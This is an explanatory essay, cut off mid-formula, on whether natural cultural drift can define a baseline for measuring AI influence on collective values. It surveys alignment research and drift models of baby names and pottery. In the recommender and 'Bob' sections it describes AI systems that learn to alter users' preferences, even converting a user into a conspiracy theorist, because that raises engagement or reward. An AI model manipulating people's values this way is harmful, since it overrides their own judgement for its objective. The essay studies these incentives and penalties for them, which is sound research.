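# Can natural cultural drift define collective values free of influence?

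## What a natural baseline for collective values would be

A natural baseline for collective values is the course a society's values would have taken without some influence that people have reason to worry about. The idea belongs mostly to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want or value. *Collective values* are what a population holds to be right or worth pursuing, as shown in its norms, institutions and survey answers. These values change from decade to decade, and AI systems may now be one cause. If someone could work out how values would have changed without AI, they could compare that with the actual change and attribute the difference to AI.

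### Agreement that a system can produce by itself

Some developers already consult the public when setting targets for their models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a multi-stage process for collecting public input and using it to train a language model. For the project behind *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four candidate answers to each of several prompts. It compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI then revised parts of the Spec where they disagreed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as continuing to evolve with public feedback.

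A figure like 80% doesn't show which side moved towards the other. This is a small worry for a single survey in 2025, but it grows if a company repeats the survey every few years while many people talk to its models in between.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and then learn them again from people who have heard them. In the paper's formal model, *n* people each make noisy observations of an unknown quantity and consult one AI adviser, who pools what everyone reports. Each person treats the adviser's view as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so that opinion is counted twice. Let *a* be the weight the adviser gives to each person's view and *b* the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where a weight of 1 means "as reliable as my own". If *n* × *a*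 × *b* is greater than 1, the group never settles on the true value. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. The paper notes that forces such as fact-checking work against this effect, but leaves open which is stronger. The model also assumes that a true value exists, which may not be the case for moral questions. The double counting still applies to values, because the public and the adviser each take the other's agreement as confirmation.

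Simpler arithmetic makes the same point. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three researchers at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Call a user's values *V* and the assistant's record of them *M*. At each step the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user, and the user moves a fraction α of the way towards the record. With the model's other causes of change left aside, subtraction gives

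V′ − M′ = (1 − α − λ)(V − M).

How fast the gap closes depends only on the sum of α and λ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is at 50 on some scale and the record puts them at 70. If only the record adjusts, by a tenth of the gap, it falls to 68. If only the user adjusts, by the same amount, they rise to 52. The gap is 18 in both cases, so a developer who measures only agreement will score the two assistants the same.

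### Ten points in ten years

Suppose a polling institute asks a random sample of 1,000 adults about a moral statement, for example on euthanasia or the treatment of animals, and 50% agree. Ten years later it puts the same statement to a new sample of 1,000, and 60% agree. Chance differences between samples of this size rarely exceed about four points, so the change is real. Between the two surveys, most adults have started using AI assistants, and developers have used surveys like this one to set the assistants' default behaviour. How many of the ten points came from natural drift?

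The answer needs a third number, which neither survey supplies: where the item would have stood without the assistants. If that number is 57, the assistants account for three points. If it is 50, they account for all ten. If it is 65, they held the public back by five points. An assistant that keeps people's values from changing also influences them. The abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor block legitimate value change.

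Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that anyone who claims a system influenced a person has to answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer, which they state formally, is the course the person would have followed if the AI had done nothing. Their model covers one person at a time, but they suggest it could also describe the changing preferences of a whole society.

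The ten points are also a net figure. A tenth of adults may have changed their minds, or 30% may have moved towards agreement while 20% moved away from it. Instead, no adult may have changed their mind, and the shift may have happened because older people who disagreed died while younger people who agreed came of age.

### Value, norm, attitude, influence, baseline

These words overlap in ordinary speech, and the survey item involves all of them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts human preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. One person may want a cigarette, plan to cut down before a holiday, think of themselves as someone who keeps promises, and care about health. A *value* is a preference in the last layer, abstract and relatively lasting.

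A *norm* belongs to a group. Setman and Kelly (2020) define norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. On an account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, a norm persists because people prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will. People may therefore keep following a rule that most of them dislike, then drop it quickly once they learn how many others dislike it, without anyone's values changing.

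An *attitude* is one person's verdict for or against a particular thing, and it is what a survey item records. Attitudes can change while values stay the same. Someone who has always cared about animals may turn against a farming method after learning how it works. Answers can also change even if the respondent has not, because the wording and order of questions affect replies, as Kanwal and Tran point out. The institute in the example therefore has to keep its wording fixed.

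*Influence* is any cause outside a person that changes what they value, whether or not anyone intends it, so it includes a parent's example and a war as well as a political advertisement. A narrower definition would imply from the start that familiar causes are harmless, and most of what people value came to them through such causes. The economist Nathan Nunn notes that beliefs and values are often cultural, meaning that people learn them from one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might slowly lose control to AI systems, observes that culture both reflects and shapes human preferences. Its example is the modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life, which people in many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible.

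A *baseline* is the course of values against which someone measures and judges a change. The freezing point of water is a useful zero for a temperature scale, but that doesn't make zero the right temperature for a room. Similarly, a baseline for values could be useful for measuring how far they have moved without showing where they ought to be.

### Influence that someone intends and influence that nobody intends

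Deliberate influence on values is old and often respectable. Kanwal and Tran trace it from Aristotle, who thought moral education should shape desire through habit, to modern public-health work on smoking. Carroll and colleagues list marketing, political campaigning, therapy, education and the government units that design "nudges" as examples.

Other influence is a by-product. Carroll and colleagues argue that most AI systems in use will affect people's preferences whether or not their makers intend it, and Qiu and colleagues describe language models' influence on opinion as largely unintended. Some cases fall between deliberate influence and by-product. Engineers may train a recommender, the software that picks the next video or post, to get as many clicks as possible. If users with altered tastes click more, training will give the recommender an incentive to alter their tastes, though no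 engineer wanted that.

Whether influence was intended matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. A regulator can forbid a deliberate campaign, but correcting a by-product requires changing what the engineers reward. Intention doesn't change how much influence is counted, so three points that a recommender added by accident still count as three points.

### Two senses of "drift"

People who hope for a natural course of values often call it "cultural drift", and the phrase has two meanings that are far apart.

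The narrow sense of "drift" comes from genetics, where it means a change in how common a gene variant is due to chance alone. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of the role of chance in culture, uses "cultural drift" in this way and contrasts it with cultural selection, a systematic tendency for people to copy one variant more than its rivals. The clearer name is *neutral drift*, which means that variants become more or less common only through chance in who copies whom, with no variant favoured.

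In the broad sense, cultural drift is any gradual change in a culture's norms and values, whatever its cause. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses this sense, rather than chance copying, when it warns of "maladaptive cultural drift", and so does the economist Robin Hanson, who has made the phrase well known. According to the summary in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he worries that the world now has far fewer cultures, so that change happens inside them and competition between them no longer weeds out the bad changes. His post *Abstraction Worsens Drift* starts from the assumption, common in the study of cultural evolution, that people inherit their values from cultural ancestors whom they choose by a few simple biases, which means the copying is not neutral.

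Tomašev and colleagues use "drift" for two different things in the same paper. In their simulation, the "smooth drift" of social conditions is a random walk, a series of equal steps in random directions. In their equations, they replace it with steady movement in a straight line to keep the algebra manageable. After 100 steps, a random walk typically ends about 10 step-lengths from its start, in any direction, while steady movement ends 100 step-lengths away in a predictable direction. Someone who explains the ten points as "just drift" may mean that they had no particular cause, or that a cause was acting all along and nobody was steering it.

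### Five readings of "natural"

"Natural" is looser still. At least five meanings are in use, and each divides the ten points differently.

*Without AI.* The natural course is the one values would have followed if AI systems had not existed or had not acted. Advertising, schooling and propaganda all count as natural here. Tomašev and colleagues split each step of change in a user's values into four parts: small random exploration, a pull towards the average of the user's neighbours, a pull towards the assistant's record, and learning from the surrounding society. Removing the assistant's part and adding up the rest does not give the natural course, because the neighbours have assistants too, and those assistants still affect the user through the neighbours. One would have to rerun the whole decade without assistants.

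If the natural course is neutral drift, values change at random, and the baseline is a spread of possible outcomes with no preferred direction. Agreement could as easily have fallen to 40% as risen to 60%.

*Following from human psychology.* People may copy some ideas more because they find them easier to remember or more appealing, which is called selection. They may also alter ideas in the same direction each time they pass them on, so that versions cluster around certain forms, which is called cultural attraction. Either way the baseline has a direction, and the ten points are natural if they go in the direction that human psychology tends to push ideas.

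On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the norms worth studying are those that emerge "without planning or design" from interactions between individuals. By that standard, a change is natural if nobody set out to bring it about, however strong its causes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats ideas and practices as variants that compete for human adopters. A person who thinks this way may call a change natural when many independent sources pushed in different directions and none dominated, even if each source meant to change people's values. This baseline still includes influence, but the influence is polycentric.

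The readings come apart as soon as one supposes a cause for the ten points:

| What raised agreement from 50% to 60% | Without AI | Random | Human psychology | Planned by nobody | Many competing sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours copied one another at random, and agreement happened to spread | natural | natural | not natural | natural | natural |
| The statement is easier to remember than its denial | natural | not natural | natural | natural | natural |
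| One ministry put the statement into every school's curriculum | natural | not natural | not natural | not natural | not natural |
| Rival churches, parties and advertisers campaigned on both sides | natural | not natural | not natural | not natural | natural |
| A click-maximising recommender showed people more of one side | not natural | not natural | arguable | natural | natural only if it had strong rivals |

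In the ministry and recommender rows, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree over whether the change was natural, because one takes "natural" to mean "without AI" and the other takes it to mean "planned by nobody".

### Three questions for every case

*Was the change free of influence?* Because the definition of influence is wide, a change passes this test only if nothing outside the people concerned altered what they value. Someone who finds this too strict can exempt some influences, but needs a reason for exempting those and not others.

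No polling institute can observe the same country in the same decade without AI, so it has to estimate the baseline from a stand-in. If agreement stood at 50 percent when AI assistants arrived and had risen five points in the decade before, the institute could set the baseline for the next decade at 55 percent, assuming the trend would have continued. It could also look at people who never use an assistant, assuming they are otherwise similar and do not talk to people who do. For single conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, offers a stricter method. Raters may record that an AI distorted a user's values only if the user connects the shift to something the AI said or did. A shift that the user credits to a therapist does not count, and where the link is unclear the answer is "Unknown" or "No". This guards against blaming the AI for every shift,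 but it misses any influence the user never noticed.

Even if someone showed that seven of the ten points were natural, they would still have to explain why an AI system should respect those seven and discount the other three. Answering "because they are natural" is an appeal to nature, the inference that something is good or legitimate because it is natural. Raters in *Who's in Charge?* separate distortion from genuine development without that inference. They look at how the user regards the change afterwards, for instance whether the user feels "talked into" a moral position and later disowns it. This test needs no estimate of what would otherwise have happened, and a change that came from outside can pass it. If the ten points came from a long public argument that many opponents heard out and found convincing, influence produced all ten, but that would be a strange reason to tell an AI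 system to aim for 50%.

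## How AI researchers have defined natural preference change

To find the missing third number in the survey example, someone has to define "without influence" precisely enough for a computer to simulate it. AI researchers first tried this with recommender systems, then with an AI that interacts with one person, and then with a population in which everyone has an assistant. Each time, they had to decide what would replace the influence they removed.

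### A user who has seen everything

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Here the reward is total engagement, such as clicks, over a long period. Such a program can earn more reward by changing its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy, either because more content exists for them or because the people who hold them click more. Engagement figures don't reveal the change, since a recommender that completely replaced someone's preferences would still score very well if the person kept clicking.

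Carroll and colleagues therefore wanted a second standard based on how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender. Their ideal is an "omniscient" user with full agency over how their own preferences develop, who can see and take in all the content instead of choosing from an algorithm's short list. No such user exists, so they approximate one with a recommender that picks items at random. Its lists are still short, but no algorithm steers the user through them. They call the changes that users would show under this recommender *natural preference shifts*.

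The omniscient user has met every published argument, which makes them very different from the user with a random feed, who has met only a few. On the wide definition of influence, the omniscient user may also be the most influenced person imaginable, because everyone has had a chance to reach them. The ideal removes only the influence of whoever would otherwise select what the user sees.

### Measuring the distance from natural preferences

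In the model, a user's preferences and an item of content are both lists of numbers, and multiplying them together gives the item's value to that user. Call the item the user picks at step *t* under the real recommender *x*, the preferences the user has by then *u*, and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender *n*. The distance between the two courses is the expected total, over all steps, of

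*x*·*u* − *x*·*n*.

If a user rates a clip 9 now but would have rated it 2 after the same time on a random feed, that clip adds 7 to the distance. The measure covers only the items the user picked, so two sets of preferences that agree on those items have zero distance, even if they differ widely on others. The distance can also be negative, when the user would have rated the picked items higher overall after the random feed.

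Carroll and colleagues train a recommender to avoid large shifts in users' preferences by adding two terms to the usual reward. One is the engagement that the same items would have produced under the user's initial preferences, and the other is the same measure under their natural preferences. They describe this as hedging their bets about how to value a change in preferences. Alone, a penalty for leaving the initial preferences would reward a system for keeping people's preferences exactly as they were.

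Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, since nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. Preferences were points on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 degrees chose more predictably, and those near 270 even more so, which gave a recommender more engagement. The researchers deliberately built in this incentive to manipulate users, and they note that not every real setting will have it. The table gives total engagement per user, averaged over 1,000 runs, as judged by three versions of the user.

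| Recommender | Preferences the user ended up with at each step | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next step's engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the next step's engagement, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

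Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users into one small region of the circle. They enjoyed what it gave them, but their natural selves would have disliked it, and the distance between the two was 8.58. The penalty cut that distance to 0.71 but also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising would not. Users of the penalised recommender rated its items lower (5.28) than their initial selves would have (6.21), so it was partly catering to preferences they no longer had.

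A real company would have to estimate all of this from clicks. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to infer preferences from choices, and used it to predict what users would become under a random feed. The prediction closely resembled the true course. The network was much less accurate when scoring the unpenalised long-term recommender under natural preferences, estimating 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, which is enough for a designer choosing between them. The polling institute would need the size of the gap, and the estimated score for the unpenalised system did not even have the right sign.

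Someone who has spent years with one recommender also has preferences it has already shaped, so a simulation that starts today will treat that influence as part of the person. Carroll and colleagues propose using later choices to estimate the preferences the user started with, then running the simulation forward from there. At best, this recovers the user's preferences on the day they joined the platform, which their schooling and the television they grew up with had already influenced.

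### The pool behind the random feed

A random recommender shows items in proportion to how many of each kind exist, which producers determine. Suppose a platform holds 100 clips about euthanasia, half in favour and half against, and a wealthy campaign adds another 100 in favour. A random feed goes from half favourable to three-quarters favourable. Any resulting change in users' opinions counts as a natural preference shift, although a campaign paid for it. An omniscient user might at least notice that the new clips all repeat one argument.

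Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users to be sensitive to the pool. They borrowed a rule from economics in which people move towards preferences that they expect will be convenient, given what they think will be available. Under a random feed, users come to expect the contents of the pool, so the "natural" preference change in the simulation is partly an adaptation to what the pool contains.

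A recommender can also change the pool of available content, because creators learn what the algorithm promotes and make more of it. If a platform switched to a random feed after ten years, the feed would draw from content that the old algorithm had encouraged. Carroll and colleagues did not simulate creators. They present natural shifts as one example of a preference change that designers might trust not to be too harmful, and they expect any list of trusted changes to leave out some harmless ones.

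### When the AI does nothing

Two years later, Carroll and colleagues gave a definition that covers any AI system that interacts with a person over time. They started from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of the possible situations, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function that scores what happens. Their version, the *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, adds the person's "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs and moods, and gives each one its own reward function. An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the situation. The same event may therefore get different scores, depending on which cognitive state's reward function is used.

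The model must include a "no operation" action, in which the AI does nothing. *Natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person would go through if the AI took this action at every step. An AI influences the person if its behaviour produces any other distribution, even if the change is helpful or unintended.

Because the definition compares distributions, a single outcome can't show whether influence occurred. Suppose that after ten years without AI assistants, agreement with the survey item could have been anywhere from 48% to 62%. The actual figure of 60% falls inside that range, but the assistants may still have made it much more likely than it would have been without them.

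Carroll and colleagues illustrate the model with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone gives a total of 30, while exposing him every time gives −100 and then 100 twice, a total of 100. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each action will therefore convert him once it plans at least three steps ahead. Natural reward evolution seems to give the right answer here, because it identifies Bob's original state as the one the AI disturbed.

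Carroll and colleagues then tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energetic she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many readers who wanted the AI to leave Bob alone will want it to nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues warn that this may be paternalistic. If both reactions are right, no rule based only on the mathematics can match them both. The natural course plays the same role in each story, though it preserves Bob's judgement and keeps Diana on the couch.

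One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the AI deceived anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but reply that designers can't in practice collect every morally relevant fact and turn it into a reward. The objection also doesn't justify the baseline. If Bob's case differs from Diana's because of deception, then the deception is what makes his AI's behavior wrong, and comparing his preferences with their natural course shows only that something changed them.

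They also tried using the natural evolution of preferences as a target for the AI in two ways, and neither worked well. The first is to score the AI's actions by the preferences the person would naturally have had. They tested this on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet although poetry would make him miserable. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. An AI that serves his natural preferences will push him into writing poetry, which he then hates. So the AI has a reason to move him away from the preferences it is serving. The second is to forbid any behaviour that alters the natural distribution of preferences. In most of their examples, that leaves the AI with nothing to do.

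A more modest proposal lets the AI influence a person only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This assumes only that the system should leave nobody worse off than if it had never existed, not that the natural course is good. It still rules out any action with Bob or Diana.

### What fills the silence

In Bob's story, Carroll and colleagues stipulate that Bob goes back to his natural state if the AI does nothing. Inaction is harder to define for a feed, because a feed has to show something. In another of their examples, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. They count showing news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes, such as Reddit, would show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. This baseline depends on other users' votes, which are a form of social influence,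 whereas the 2022 stand-in for having no recommender was a random list.

A chat assistant can at least stay silent, but a user who would have asked it about euthanasia may then ask a search engine, a sister or a priest, and each may push in a different direction. Agreement might have reached 65% if those conversations had moved to a party's website, or stayed at 50% if they had moved to a church. The instruction "do nothing" doesn't determine which of these outcomes counts as natural. Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy because it helps them analyse AI systems in theory, and they advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

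Some researchers hope to make the natural course matter less by changing how systems learn. Carroll and colleagues group their own 2022 method with one that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt published the same year, because both resemble scoring a system by the preferences people would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues describe the aim of this work as keeping a system from discovering during training that it can gain by changing people. This relies on the hope that accidental effects are milder than effects a system has learned to pursue, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. The condition fails in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender. Removing a system's incentive to change people may therefore leave them changed, and someone would still have to compare the result with a baseline.

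### A population with assistants

Tomašev and colleagues ask what happens when everyone has an assistant. By default, they simulate 1,000 people, each with values on 60 scales. Values change through the four forces already listed. They represent the society that people learn from as an "environment", the set of values that would serve people best under current conditions. It shifts by 0.002 at every step, and people try to keep up. The default weights are 0.05 for neighbours, 0.05 for learning and 0.1 for the assistant, so at the same distance the assistant pulls twice as hard as neighbours or learning. These weights are assumptions rather than measurements, though the paper cites experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions.

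The assistant slows people down because its record of them is always slightly out of date. In the simplest case, there is one user with no neighbours, and the environment moves 0.002 per step in one direction. The record closes a tenth of its gap to the user at each step, so it must trail the user by 0.02 to move at the same speed. The assistant pulls the user back by a tenth of that gap, or 0.002 per step. To keep pace with the environment, the user therefore needs a forward pull of 0.004 per step, half to cancel the assistant's pull and half to move forward. Learning pulls the user forward by a twentieth of their distance from the environment, so the user must trail it by 0.08.

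In general, with α for the assistant's pull on the user, λ for the speed at which the record updates, *w* for the learning weight and *v* for the drift per step,

lag = *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

With the default values, the lag is 0.002 × 0.2 / 0.005, or 0.08. With no pull from the assistant, α is zero and the lag is 0.002 / 0.05, or 0.04. If a step were a month, the user with an assistant would lag by 40 months and the user without one by 20.

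The gap between user and assistant is *v*/λ, or 0.02, however strongly the assistant pulls. If α rises to 0.5, the user's lag triples to 0.24, but the record still trails the user by 0.02, so a measure of agreement would again miss the difference. Tomašev and colleagues also work out an extension in which people learn about society through the assistant, which increases the lag. If half of what a user learns passes through the assistant's record, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

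Tomašev and colleagues call the user with α set to zero a "free user". In their simulations, this person is free only of the AI's influence, while neighbours and the environment still act on them with the same weights as before. The difference between 0.08 and 0.04 is a sensible measure of what the assistant added. It doesn't show what the person would value without any influence, because everyone in the model is always influenced by something.

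### What neighbours do without any AI

Human contact alone can produce large changes in this model. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups living under different conditions, so that the best value on some scale is +1 for one and −1 for the other. Without contact, each group would settle at its own best value. With contact, and the default weights for neighbours and learning, they settle at +0.33 and −0.33 before any AI is added. Suppose assistants also carry a developer's fixed values, set at zero, and the assistant's record moves towards those values as fast as it moves towards the user. The groups then settle at +0.25 and −0.25. Relative to the baseline without AI, the developer's values have moved each group by 0.08, but its neighbours had already moved it 0.67 from its own best value. Tomašev and colleagues call the merging of groups "normative mode collapse". As social ties become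 very strong, everyone approaches the overall average, even without an assistant.

Influence between neighbours can also change a survey result without changing the population's average values. Tomašev and colleagues prove that social influence has no effect on that average if everyone faces the same environment and neighbours influence each other equally. But a survey item counts the people on one side of a line. If three neighbours stand at 90, 40 and 40 on a scale where anyone above 50 says "agree", only one agrees. If they then talk until they all reach their average of about 57, all three agree. Some of the ten points in the survey could have come about this way, without any outside influence.

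The proof doesn't apply when a few people have large audiences. In that case, the outdated values of a well-connected minority spread to everyone else, and the same can happen if an assistant keeps that minority's values outdated. AI systems may also mediate messages between neighbours, since many people now use them to help write and read messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), who use a related model to show that such systems can amplify biases across a network.

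### An environment that people make

In the basic model, the environment moves by itself and people follow. Real norms depend partly on what people already value, so Tomašev and colleagues add a version in which the environment also moves towards the population's average. If this pull has a weight of 0.05, the same as learning, their formula has the environment moving at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even when assistants have no pull. With the default assistants, it moves at a third of that speed. People who lag behind slow their institutions, and slower institutions give people less to catch up with, which they call "double stagnation". A comparison with a world without AI must therefore simulate institutions as well as individuals, because laws and customs would also have been different.

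The model has no births or deaths, so people dying or coming of age cannot change the survey result. Tomašev and colleagues say that it is reasonable only for periods within one generation. They also acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that their measure of well-being assumes the environment is always moving in the right direction, so a lagging user is always worse off. If society were moving towards weaker protection of human rights, a user whose assistant kept them 40 months behind might have better values than the rest of society.

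As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that relaxes its pull when its user has fallen far behind the environment and restores it once the user has caught up. This works well in simulations because the program has the environment's exact position. They note that a real system would have to estimate the distance between user and environment from indirect signals. It would also need to tell a user who has fallen behind the environment from one who disagrees with it.

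## Baby names, pottery and English verbs: random copying as a baseline

Every baseline in the AI papers needed an account of how people change without the AI's influence, and the researchers had to assume most of it. Biologists and archaeologists already had a simple account called neutral drift, in which chance alone decides who copies whom. No campaign, algorithm or pull towards a particular answer shapes the process, so it is perhaps the most literal version of a natural course. Researchers have also compared it with real records, some covering centuries.

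### Copying at random, step by step

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan describe the standard model in *Random drift and culture change* (2004). It has *N* people, each with one variant of something, such as a first name or a pattern on a pot. In each round, *N* new people replace the old ones. Each newcomer copies the variant of a randomly chosen person from the previous round or, with a small probability μ, invents a new one. With 15 people and a μ of 0.2, about three invent in each round and the other twelve copy.

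Suppose at first that nobody invents anything and that a share *p* of the people hold some variant. Each newcomer has probability *p* of copying it, so the number who end up with it behaves like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a weighted coin. On average, the share in the next round is *p* again. The actual share typically misses that average by

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

This quantity is the standard deviation, or "spread" for short. About two-thirds of outcomes fall within one spread of the average. If half the people hold the variant, the spread is 5 percentage points with 100 people and half a point with 10,000.

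Each round starts wherever the last one ended, so the misses add up. After *t* rounds the spread is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*t*]),

which is close to √*t* times the spread of a single round as long as *t* is much smaller than *N*. In the long run everyone holds the same variant, because a share of 0% or 100% can no longer change. The average over many runs is still *p*, and the only shares left are 0 and 1, so a variant's chance of taking over must equal its starting share. A view that half the population holds has an even chance of becoming universal, and a view that 1% hold has one chance in a hundred. This takes a long time in a large population, about 1.4 × *N* rounds on average from an even split.

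If a fraction μ of the choices in each round go to something new, every existing variant eventually dies out, as Kandler and Crema (2019) point out in their review *Analysing Cultural Frequency Data*. Most inventions disappear almost at once, since a variant with a single holder has roughly a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round. A few become very popular, and nobody can predict which. A survey item with two answers leaves no room for invention, so the model without invention applies to it.

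### Names, pots and patents

To see what pattern this process would leave in a historical record, Bentley and colleagues simulated it for 1,000 rounds and counted how often each variant appeared. Many variants appeared a few times and a handful appeared thousands of times. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the counts fell close to a straight line, a pattern called a power law.

Bentley and colleagues then looked for the same line in real data. In a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census, with 4,275 women's names and 1,219 men's names, both sets of names gave nearly straight lines. The women's line was steeper, as they expected from the simulations for a group with more invention. Using only the ratio of the two numbers of names, they predicted a difference in slope of 0.13, and the birth records for each decade gave 0.14. The lines were also fairly straight for pots from early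 farming settlements on the Merzbach, a small river near Bonn, where potters used 35 types of motif over about 400 years. Patents fitted less well. They treated each citation of an earlier patent as copying, and the line flattened out among rarely cited patents. They suspected that some patents kept being cited because patent-office rules make applicants cite relevant inventions.

They concluded that cultural and economic choices are often "value-neutral". That is a strong conclusion to draw from straight lines, and they gave reasons for caution. Geneticists have shown that selection can leave nearly the same pattern as drift if its direction keeps fluctuating. Neutrality among the names people use also doesn't mean that any name would do. Parents seem to choose boys' names from a narrower range than girls' names, so something limits the choice before the copying starts. Opinions could work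 the same way. Views on assisted dying might drift between two positions that a society tolerates, while a third that nearly everyone finds monstrous never spreads. Drift would then describe how views move within those limits without explaining the limits.

Most parents could give reasons for the name they chose, but their choices together can still look like random copying. Kandler and Shennan (2013), in *A non-equilibrium neutral model for analysing cultural change*, argue that if everyone copies for a different reason, the reasons can cancel out and leave no overall direction. Kandler and Crema simulated 500 people, some of whom preferred common variants while others preferred rare ones, with an average preference of zero. The variety in the population matched what random copying would produce when the preferences differed only a little, but not when they differed more. So a record of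 opinions that looks like random copying could come from people who had thought hard about the question.

### Rare names and long-lived motifs

Many public records of names leave out the rare ones to protect privacy, but O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, had every name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013, including those given to only one child. They also derived the pattern mathematically for a version of the model in which people enter and leave one at a time. In that version, the line falls away more steeply among the most common variants, but its slope is otherwise 3/2, whatever the population size and the rate of invention. This undercuts the rule that Bentley and colleagues used to predict the slope, which made it depend on both.

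The complete record did not fit random copying. The best-fitting neutral model had too many names of middling popularity, too few that appeared only once, and too few that were very popular. A model with a bias against new names fitted better, provided that the bias faded as soon as a second family had used the name. The conclusion changed when O'Dwyer and Kandler left out rare names. Without the names that had fewer than five bearers over the whole 70 years, the record was consistent with random copying. When they instead removed from each year the names with fewer than five bearers in that year, parents seemed to favour novelty. O'Dwyer and Kandler claim only that a bias against new names could explain the full record and random copying couldn't, not that parents actually dislike new names.

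An opinion survey is rather like the shortened list of names, because it offers a few answers and records nothing about positions that hardly anyone holds. So even if the answers fitted random copying well, that would be weak evidence that people had copied at random.

Kandler and Shennan used a different test on decorated pots from south-west Germany, made by the same early farming culture as those from the Merzbach. They counted how many of the motifs in use at the start of each period were still in use at its end. Random copying steadily loses rare motifs, which limits how many should survive. They assumed one round of copying a year, because potters in temperate climates mostly worked in one stretch each year. More motifs survived than random copying could account for. More frequent copying would make the mismatch even larger, because more rounds lose more motifs.

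Kandler and Shennan also tested whether adding a preference for rare motifs could explain the data. In one period, a preference strong enough for all ten surviving motifs to persist gave the wrong frequencies for four of them, while a weaker one made it unlikely that so many would survive. This explanation fitted only one of the six transitions between periods. They concluded that some selective force had acted on the pottery, but they could not identify it. Shennan had also worked on the 2004 paper, but it used different data and a different test.

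Later work also weakened the case that random copying explains baby names. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) reports that neutral evolution cannot explain why names rise and fall in cycles. In the version published in 2022, names given to about 1 in 10,000 newborns grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. According to the University of Michigan's *What's in a name?*, parents become less likely to choose a name as it becomes more popular. A similar bias appeared in the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and biblical names had an advantage at every level of popularity.

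With opinions, the bias might run the other way, because people often side with a majority. Suppose agreement moves from 50% to 52% by luck, and people then lean towards whichever answer is ahead. The lead will grow without further luck. A researcher testing for drift could well find a systematic force, even though neither answer had any advantage of its own when the decade began.

### "Sneaked" and "snuck"

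Kandler and Crema advise researchers to look at how variants change over time, because different kinds of copying can produce the same mix of variants at a single point in time. Language suits this approach because people have left dated texts for centuries. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues counted about 700,000 uses of 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. For each verb, they asked whether chance alone could explain the change in the share of each form.

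Their method was the *Frequency Increment Test*, which comes from genetics. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) explain how it works in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*. If a variant has share *v* at one date and *v*′ at the next, and *d* is the time between them, the test converts the change into

*Y* = (*v*′ − *v*) / √(2*v*(1 − *v*)*d*).

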